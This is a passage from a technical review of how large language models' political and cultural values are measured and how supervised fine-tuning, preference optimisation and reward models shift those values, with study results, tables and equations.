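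Later work supports that suspicion. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. These questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I like to be in charge" and "I prefer to follow". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but the models tended to agree with both. Response habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. An update that only made a model more likely to agree with statements could therefore change its scores on many values at once.

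Researchers still use the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons because models lean in the same direction across different tests, though it accepts that the test does not capture open-ended reasoning. This reasonably supports claims about the direction of a model's leaning, but gives less support to claims about how far a model has moved. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a wider test of robustness, in which Rupprecht and colleagues used World Values Survey questions. They found that larger models were generally steadier, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrases and to the order of the options.

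The order of the answer options may matter more than the wording of the prompt. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of open models on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values. They measured how often a model kept to its most common answer when the prompt changed. The overall figure was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions and values. On opinions and values, it was 0.888 when the prompt was paraphrased and 0.933 when synonyms were swapped in, but only 0.328 when the options were reordered. The lowest possible figure on a question with four options is 0.25, so the models seem to have followed an option's position at least as much as its content.

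*GYROval* has this weakness too. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or "emancipative" option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that preferred the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative, and an update that changed this preference would look like a value shift. Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal the error. Asking every question in both orders would, but it would double the number of queries.

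### Stability, extrapolation and steering

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models: that results stay stable when the format changes, that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues predicts its closeness on others, and that prompts can make a model represent a particular culture. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

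One stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only whether the options were listed in ascending or descending order and whether the model answered with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. Changing the format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

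In a less direct test, they had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated 600 pairs of these letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had an effect size of 0.77 for long-term orientation but 0.015 for power distance. Describing the model as a career coach, a job applicant or a hiring manager changed the results significantly on three of the six dimensions. The instability therefore varied widely by dimension, and the researchers accept that the assumptions may hold in particular circumstances.

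To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had the five models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked how well they could recover those groups using fewer dimensions. With one or two, they did little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so this result is better evidence about Hofstede's dimensions than about models. Each model also answered for only a fifth of the countries, so the results mix differences between countries with differences between models.

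In the steering experiment, the models were told to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt optimised by software on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94, so conclusions about steerability depend heavily on the prompt. The comparison is also demanding, because country averages lie closer together than individuals do, so a real citizen who gave one answer per question might well fail it.

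Khan and colleagues' final example is the most useful for comparing versions. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found, using forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for every pair of 11 countries. If researchers had tested one version of a model without the neutral option and the next version with it, a serious bias would have seemed to disappear. A change in how readily a model chooses the neutral option could have a similar effect even if the scale stayed the same.

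### Refusals as missing answers

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models on the map because each refused at least one question. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% for major models on standard human questionnaires.

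The missing answers are concentrated in the most contested questions, which best distinguish countries on the map. That makes them a bigger problem than random gaps, which would only leave less data. Safety training makes models more cautious about these topics, so updating that training can change which answers a researcher sees.

Suppose an old version receives 100 wordings of the abortion question, refuses 40 and averages 8 on the other 60. The new version gives the same answers to those 60 but also answers the 40 that the old version refused, averaging 5 on them. The overall average falls by 1.2 points to 6.8. The model seems to have become less accepting of abortion, but the whole drop comes from wordings that the old version refused to answer.

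It is safest to compare only the prompts that both versions answered and to report the change in refusals separately. In the example, the value shift is then zero, and refusals fall from 40% to none. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of models' values across Europe, similarly identifies the questions that all of its models answered. A researcher can also calculate the range in which the old version's average could have fallen. It would have been 5.2 if all 40 missing answers had been 1, and 8.8 if they had all been 10. The new average of 6.8 is within that range, so the overall averages alone do not establish a shift in either direction.

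Filling the gaps with an invented answer is riskier. Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT-7B's missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale. This put the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa, but they warn against treating this as a real position. Replacement does little harm when refusals are rare. In Didenko and colleagues' English test, fewer than 2% of answers were missing, and replacing them with the most common answer to the same question hardly affected how consistently the models ranked.

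Refusals can make a model look steadier than it is. AceGPT-7B answered the question about God under only four of the 30 prompts. Those four answers were identical, so its spread across prompts was zero. When the researchers repeated a single prompt with different seeds, the model answered five times out of ten, and its answers fell near both ends of the ten-point scale. Chance can also affect whether a model refuses. At the higher randomness used in the seed test, Llama3.1-8B answered the question about homosexuality three times out of ten.

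A model that declines to rate abortion may have no hidden rating to recover. It has expressed no value on abortion, at least in reply to that prompt. A change from declining to answering 8 may matter more to users than a change from 7 to 8, but it is a different kind of change, and the two can't be told apart from an average.

### Whether the survey is comparable between countries

The human side of the comparison is also in dispute. Before comparing countries' averages, many survey researchers require measurement invariance, which means that the questions work in the same way in each country. The requirement comes in three levels:

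- Configural invariance: the same questions group together in every country.
- Metric invariance: a given difference in the underlying value goes with the same difference in answers everywhere.
- Scalar invariance: people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

*Clusters of cultures* describes the view that only scalar invariance justifies comparing averages. For example, the map uses a question about signing petitions. Where signing one is dangerous, people may say they would never do it even if they value participation as much as people elsewhere. Their country's lower score would then partly reflect the danger.

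Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, looked for the map's two dimensions in people's answers and found little evidence of either. They found somewhat more evidence for Welzel's revised dimensions, secular and emancipative values. But neither pair seemed very comparable across countries, except among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies.

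Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that this was the wrong test. They argued that patterns among country averages are real even when individuals' answers show no such pattern, and that an index should be judged by its links to things outside the survey. Emancipative values are strongly linked to such things across countries, even where individuals' answers to the separate questions do not correlate.

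The survey methodologist Maksim Rudnev objected in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that an index can predict many things and still measure something other than its name suggests. A middling score, Rudnev argued, could reflect tolerance of homosexuality, a belief in independence for children, or a moderate amount of both. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) called the problem overstated and attributed much of it to arithmetic, because answers have little room to vary together when a country's average is close to the end of a scale. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statistical methods exist for such scales. They added that using an index's links to outside variables to prove comparability is circular, because comparing those links between countries already assumes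 that the index means the same thing in each.

The dispute matters most for claims about models such as "GPT-4o is close to Finland and far from Jordan". Alemán and Woods's findings suggest that comparison may be valid for countries like Finland but not for countries like Jordan. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan may therefore reflect both a difference in values and a difference in how the questions work there. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* notes that researchers have found stronger evidence of comparability for a short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey. That evidence includes metric invariance, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which is stricter.

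Welzel and Inglehart's defence rests on links between a country's score and other facts about the country, so it does not automatically apply to models, which have no institutions or economy. The nearest equivalent would be evidence that a model's score predicts what it does in other tasks. Researchers also cannot assume that a questionnaire works for models as it does for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes a study in which a standard personality questionnaire failed tests of invariance when three models took it, partly because the models agreed with opposite statements.

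Comparing two versions of the same model avoids part of this problem. If the old version rates abortion 4 and the new one rates it 8 across the same large set of prompts, the difference does not depend on what the question measures in Jordan. What the question measures there still affects map coordinates, because their weights come from the countries' answers. This is another reason to compare the two versions' answers directly.

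## Experiments that follow values through the stages of training

To find out which part of training causes a value shift, researchers can ask a model the same questions at successive checkpoints. Bhatia and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts*, released in October 2025 and later revised.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters (weights) and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. GPT-4o rewrote these as well-formed questions and removed any that didn't involve a dispute over values. The researchers kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, religion, family and immigration. Most PRISM contributors were fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe, so the 550 questions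 mostly cover what people argue about there. The researchers give indigenous land rights as an example of an issue they probably missed.

GPT-4o also classified the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases. But a label can be ambiguous even when judges agree on it. "Neutral" covers both a balanced answer and a refusal to take a position. And when one fine-tuning run raised "support" on the topic of racism by 0.13, the model may have been treating racism as a serious problem rather than approving of it.

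The study describes each shift with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time is the share of the training steps that pass before the stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

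During one run of supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration became more neutral. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, while support fell by 0.12 and opposition by 0.26. Neutrality had a drift time of 0.09, meaning that it came close to its peak within about the first tenth of training. The shift may have been even faster, because the team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 was the shortest drift time they could have recorded.

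Drift time means little when the drift magnitude is small. In one run with Qwen-3-4B, support for abortion changed by 0.00 with a drift time of 1.00, but that drift time only marks the point in training when random fluctuation peaked.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and the English part they used has about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, mostly practical tasks. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers in Alpaca.

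The immigration result above comes from WildChat. Training the same base model on Alpaca instead raised support by 0.15, lowered opposition by 0.15 and barely changed neutrality. For example, when asked whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration", the Qwen-3-4B base model replied that we should not, because immigrants enrich communities and the economy. After training on WildChat, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then set out arguments on both sides. After training on Alpaca, it wrote that closing the gates was not a good idea.

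These results follow the content of the datasets closely. The team searched each dataset for examples that resembled the test questions and classified their stances in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The training objective gives a reason to expect this. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

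where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the example answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same proportions as the data. If about seven in ten replies to contested questions avoid taking sides, a model that fits the data well will avoid taking sides about as often. WildChat's replies came from a model known for cautious, refusal-like answers, so fine-tuning on them passed on another company's policy on contested questions along with the ability to hold a conversation.

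The size of the effect depended on the topic. In Llama-3-3B, WildChat raised neutrality by 0.73 on abortion, 0.46 on religion, 0.29 on family and 0.14 on racism. On immigration, it raised neutrality by 0.31 to 0.38 across the four models. Alpaca's effect was less consistent. It raised support for immigration by 0.15 and 0.13 in the two Llama models, but by only 0.01 and 0.07 in the two Qwen models. The Qwen models may already have been about as supportive as the dataset, in which case fine-tuning preserved a stance they had acquired in pretraining.

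Only the base models' prompts ended in "Response:", and this small difference from the fine-tuned models' prompts could affect the size of these shifts. Also, because "neutral" includes refusals, much of WildChat's effect may be a change in how often the model declines to answer rather than in the opinions it expresses.

### Ordinary preference data

The team next applied three preference optimisation methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to the fine-tuned models. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, while HH-RLHF contains answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They concluded that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift".

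Their figures support that conclusion for abortion but not for climate change. The table compares changes in neutrality for Llama-3-3B, assuming the UltraFeedback figures describe the WildChat version of the model, as the surrounding text implies.

| Topic | Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat | Then PPO | Or DPO | Or SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
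| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

On climate change, SimPO removed almost all the neutrality that supervised fine-tuning had added. Support for climate action rose by 0.27 with SimPO and by 0.20 with PPO. A developer would probably not consider a shift of that size between two releases minimal. Neutrality fell in all nine cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Raters who score answers for helpfulness may prefer direct answers to evasive ones, even when they aren't asked to judge the politics.

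Still, most of these shifts are smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preference data. Preference optimisation trains a model on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, but in the public datasets the two usually take similar stances and differ in style or tone. Suppose both answers to a question about immigration are supportive, but the chosen one is better organised. Making the model more supportive would raise the probability of both answers, so training mainly pushes it towards better organisation. The researchers call the difference in stance between the two answers the "value gap".

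### Preference data with opposed stances

To test this explanation, the team built a dataset with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. In one condition the team labelled the supportive answer as chosen, and in the other they swapped the labels. The text was identical in both conditions, so any difference between the resulting models comes from which answer training favoured.

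The table gives the results for immigration. Each figure is the change in the stance that training favoured.

| Method | WildChat model, towards support | WildChat model, towards opposition | Alpaca model, towards support | Alpaca model, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

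The WildChat columns describe Llama-3-3B. The appendix lists identical Alpaca shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B on every topic, to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error, so the Alpaca columns should count as evidence about only one model.

DPO can clearly change a model's expressed values when the data contain a contrast. Training the WildChat model to oppose abortion raised its opposition by 0.90. Capability tests would not have revealed such a change. Two Alpaca versions of Llama-3-3B, trained with DPO in opposite directions, scored 49.3% and 50.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

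#### PPO

PPO looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that distance. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to this penalty and report larger shifts when they lowered it.

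The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca model moved by 0.37 towards opposition under the same method. PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Fine-tuning on WildChat had reduced Llama-3-3B's opposition to immigration by 0.26, compared with 0.15 for Alpaca, so the WildChat model probably wrote fewer opposing answers for the reward model to score highly. If so, PPO's effect depends heavily on which answers the model tends to write after the previous stage.

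#### DPO

DPO compares the model's current probability for an answer $y$ with the starting model's, using the logarithm of their ratio:

$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then minimises the following loss, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big]$$

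Training raises the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's. An answer that starts at 2% therefore needs a far larger proportional increase to become dominant than one that starts at 30%. This fits the researchers' description of DPO as strongly amplifying stances the model already expresses but only partly shifting it towards those it rarely expresses.

The full results fit that description less well. The main text reports the 0.46 for immigration as a rise in support, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46, while neutrality fell by 0.40 and support by 0.06. That is a partial shift, as the researchers say. On abortion, the 0.90 rise in opposition is close to a complete reversal, since opposition can't have started above 0.10. On six of the 11 topics, training towards opposition moved the WildChat model further than training towards support did, although support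 had less room to rise on some of them.

The paper is also unclear about the effect of $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the main DPO experiments. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, but the formula suggests the opposite. The gradient from a pair of answers is largest at the start of training and falls to about a quarter of its initial size once the number that $\sigma$ converts reaches 2. That requires the two log ratios to differ by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 4 when $\beta = 0.5$, so the model can stop much closer to where it began with the larger value. A small $\beta$ also shrinks each gradient, which could limit movement in a short run, but common training software largely cancels that effect. The appendix charts the results for different values of $\beta$ without describing their direction, so the question remains open.

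#### SimPO

SimPO's loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the length of each answer, $|y|$, keeps long answers from losing just because they contain more words, and $\gamma$ is the required margin. SimPO caused much smaller shifts than DPO, even though one might expect the largest shifts from a method that ignores the starting model. The researchers suspected that the margin was responsible, but changing it made little difference.

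The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is a more likely cause. The team followed the usual recommendations for each method, so the learning rate was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore compares three typical setups, and DPO's larger effect may come as much from its larger adjustments as from its formula. A test with matched learning rates would help separate the two.

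Training towards a stance also did not always produce that stance. When the team used SimPO to train the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B against gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, support fell by 0.15, but neutrality rose by 0.16 and opposition did not rise. DPO had a similar effect on Qwen-3-4B for climate change, where support fell by 0.37 and most of that shifted to neutrality. Training that makes supportive answers less likely does not determine what the model will write instead.

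### Before and after the whole of post-training

In practice, developers combine these stages, and researchers can usually compare only the published models from before and after them. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. They gave the models short scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference, and asked them to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. In one scenario, a guest in India can wait for the host to begin the meal or start while the food is hot.

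Post-training moved the five model families in different directions. Llama became much more willing to allow the personal preference, and Qwen became slightly more willing. Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo moved towards following the custom, with Mistral moving furthest. So post-training did not consistently make models more individualistic, at least on this test.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' documentation. Meta describes training Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which could teach a model to treat a stated preference as a goal to serve. Mistral describes its model mainly as a demonstration that the base model can be fine-tuned. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and OLMo does not fit the pattern, since it moved towards custom even though its post-training included DPO on data similar to UltraFeedback. The comparison also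 treats each developer's post-training as a single step, so it cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation caused the change.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) comes closer to separating the stages in large commercial models. Engels and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's own data, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, training that adjusts a model according to scores for its output.

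The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also checked the models' replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts for unwanted behaviour. None of these checks measured views on religion or family, and the researchers warn against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. But the result is consistent with the finding in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning can settle much of a model's behaviour before later stages begin, and it comes from models far larger than 8 billion parameters.

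Knowing the stage does not tell a developer which examples to remove. A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied included negative emotion and confusion about the date. If values behave the same way, deleting the openly political answers from a dataset would not guarantee a model without political leanings.

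### The contribution of pretraining

Engels and colleagues attribute Gemini's behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need to give different base models the same later training.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues followed values through the training of reward models. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model on human preferences. Christian and colleagues asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score the model gave each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, they found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had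 trained both on the same preference data.

The new study tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such questions. It used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring words.

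Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference at earlier stages of training. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both after instruction tuning and after pretraining alone. They also trained their own reward models from both families, using identical settings and preference data. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

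To compare whole model families, they used the same kind of log ratio that appears in DPO:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Training model 1 on this reward would turn it into model 2, where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. When the researchers weighted the ratio to ignore words that neither model was likely to use, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning the smallest Gemma 2 model into Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

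One-word answers are a narrow measure of values, and Llama and Gemma differ in so many ways that the experiment cannot identify what in their pretraining caused the difference. A reward model's preference for "Freedom" also doesn't show what an assistant trained with it would write about immigration. But the result shows that models built on different base models can keep different value leanings even when trained on identical preference data. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes from a study of 106 models that instruction tuning fails to overwrite a model's underlying preferences. That is hard to reconcile with WildChat's large effect on expressed values, unless those preferences can persist without appearing in the answers.

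The base model is therefore another possible source of a value shift. If a company moves its assistant to a new base model, the new version could answer differently even if the company reuses all its fine-tuning and preference data. With PPO, values could also shift if the company keeps the assistant's base model and changes only the one underneath its reward model.

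## Experiments that train a model towards one group's values

When Bhatia and colleagues trained models to support or oppose immigration, every pair of answers in a model's training data favoured the same side. Real training data is usually more mixed. A company that collects preferences from thousands of people might find that 60% prefer one kind of answer about abortion and 40% prefer another. Liu and colleagues tested what models learn from mixtures like this.

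### Training on mixed opinions

The experiments compared two groups of Americans at a time, using only the OpinionQA questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

The researchers used half of these questions for training and reworded each one 25 ways, which made 2,500 examples for political party. They built 11 versions of the dataset, raising the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. All 11 versions used the same questions, so differences between the models come from the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both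 in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture.

To score a model, they counted the questions on which it gave each group's most common answer, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and ignored answers that matched neither. The agreement score is the first group's share:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the training examples that carry the first group's answer. The amplification score is the distance by which agreement overshoots that share:

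$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

In the experiment, 60% of the examples in one SFT dataset had the Democratic answer. After training on it, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, meaning it matched the Democratic answer on 72% of the questions where it matched either party. Its amplification score was therefore $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$.

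The table shows the average amplification over the three models and three pairs of groups, for mixtures from 10% to 90% (leaving out 50%).

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

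An agreement score can't exceed 1, so the highest possible average is 0.25, and SFT followed by DPO reached about two thirds of that. Despite the negative scores in the last column, the models' answers to questions that training had not covered still moved towards the larger group. They moved by less than the imbalance in the data, and the movement levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

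Some of the amplification probably comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most likely answer. SFT pushes a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, but a model that learned a 60–40 split perfectly on every question would always have the majority's answer as its most likely one, so its agreement score would be 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification persisted but shrank on all five paths, with the largest drop for SFT. People who use a model with its randomness set low would still see the stronger amplification, because they mostly get the most likely answer.

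Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to reason before answering. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning after being told which answer to justify. The trained models' agreement scores then roughly matched the data, so a dataset that was 80% Democratic still produced a model with a strong preference, siding with Democrats on about 80% of the questions.

The researchers suggest that amplification may have been weaker after GRPO because that stage had little to learn from. When all eight answers sampled for a prompt chose the same option, their rewards barely differed. This is more likely when GRPO follows DPO, which makes a model very confident. If so, the score of 0.04 is low because the last stage changed the model less, and it isn't evidence that GRPO represents both groups fairly.

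The order of the answer options is a more serious problem. When the team reversed it, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, so that more Democratic training data made a model look more Republican. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, sometimes greatly. The models had evidently learned which number to give as well as, or instead of, which opinion to express. Amplification persisted across two other changes of wording, three random seeds and the addition of five times as many general-knowledge examples, so the result isn't meaningless. But an agreement score of 0.72 is weak evidence of how a model would discuss politics in ordinary prose.

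### Why a small majority can become a strong preference

The mathematics of preference optimisation also gives a reason to expect it to amplify a majority. DPO and PPO have the same objective, which weighs the reward $r$ against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies that penalty by $1/\beta$, rather than by $\beta$ as in the previous section, so here a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

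At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires the quantity

$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

to be the same for every answer $y$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(\beta r)$. If we compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

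$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\big(\beta\,(r_a - r_b)\big)$$

If the two answers start out equally likely and $a$ has a reward 0.2 higher, then with $\beta = 10$ the odds in favour of $a$ become $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. With $\beta = 20$, they become $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. If $a$ had started at 10%, it would end at 45% with $\beta = 10$ and 86% with $\beta = 20$.

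A small majority of raters is enough to produce a reward gap of 0.2. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, with a loss that is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers $a$. If 55% of raters prefer it, the gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used a value of 0.1 for DPO, which corresponds to $\beta = 10$. At that setting, DPO data in which 55% of the pairs favour one side would, if training reached its optimum, produce a model that takes that side 88% of the time.

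The formula describes the direction in which training pushes a model and the optimum where it would eventually stop, but actual training often ends well short of that optimum. The GRPO runs in the mixed-opinion experiment had no penalty, so the formula predicts that the majority's answer would take over completely, yet those runs amplified that answer less than DPO did.

To test the effect of disagreement, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on preference data in which 100%, 75% or 55% of the labels favoured one side of a cultural question, then used them to train Llama-3.1. With a very weak penalty ($\beta = 1000$), the favoured side became the default answer on 92%, 93% and 70% of the test questions, so a 25% minority had no visible effect on the default answers. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 5$), the figures were 52%, 58% and 47%, so the defaults had hardly changed. The reward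 models trained on the 55% data typically learned a reward gap between the two sides of 0.01 or less, far below the theoretical 0.2, probably because each received only six or seven training steps. With more thorough training of the reward model, the 45% minority might well have had no effect on the default answers either.

They also propose a remedy, which is to add a second penalty for departing from a mix of views that the developer specifies. The best solution then gives each view $s$ a probability

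$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RL}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p_{\text{RL}}$ is the mix that ordinary training would produce, $q$ is the developer's target and $\alpha$ is larger when the new penalty is stronger. If ordinary training would give a 98–2 split, the target is 50–50 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the result is 87.5% to 12.5%. The minority view remains visible but is still far from the target. The team has tried a version of this in only two small experiments, where it moved the mix of views closer to the target. Someone also has to choose the target, which is a political decision as much as a technical one.

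### Removing a preference and passing it on

A developer who finds that a model is one-sided will probably try to correct it with more training. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama, whose agreement scores ranged from 0.00 (fully Republican) to 0.99 (almost fully Democratic), and trained each one further on every mixture.

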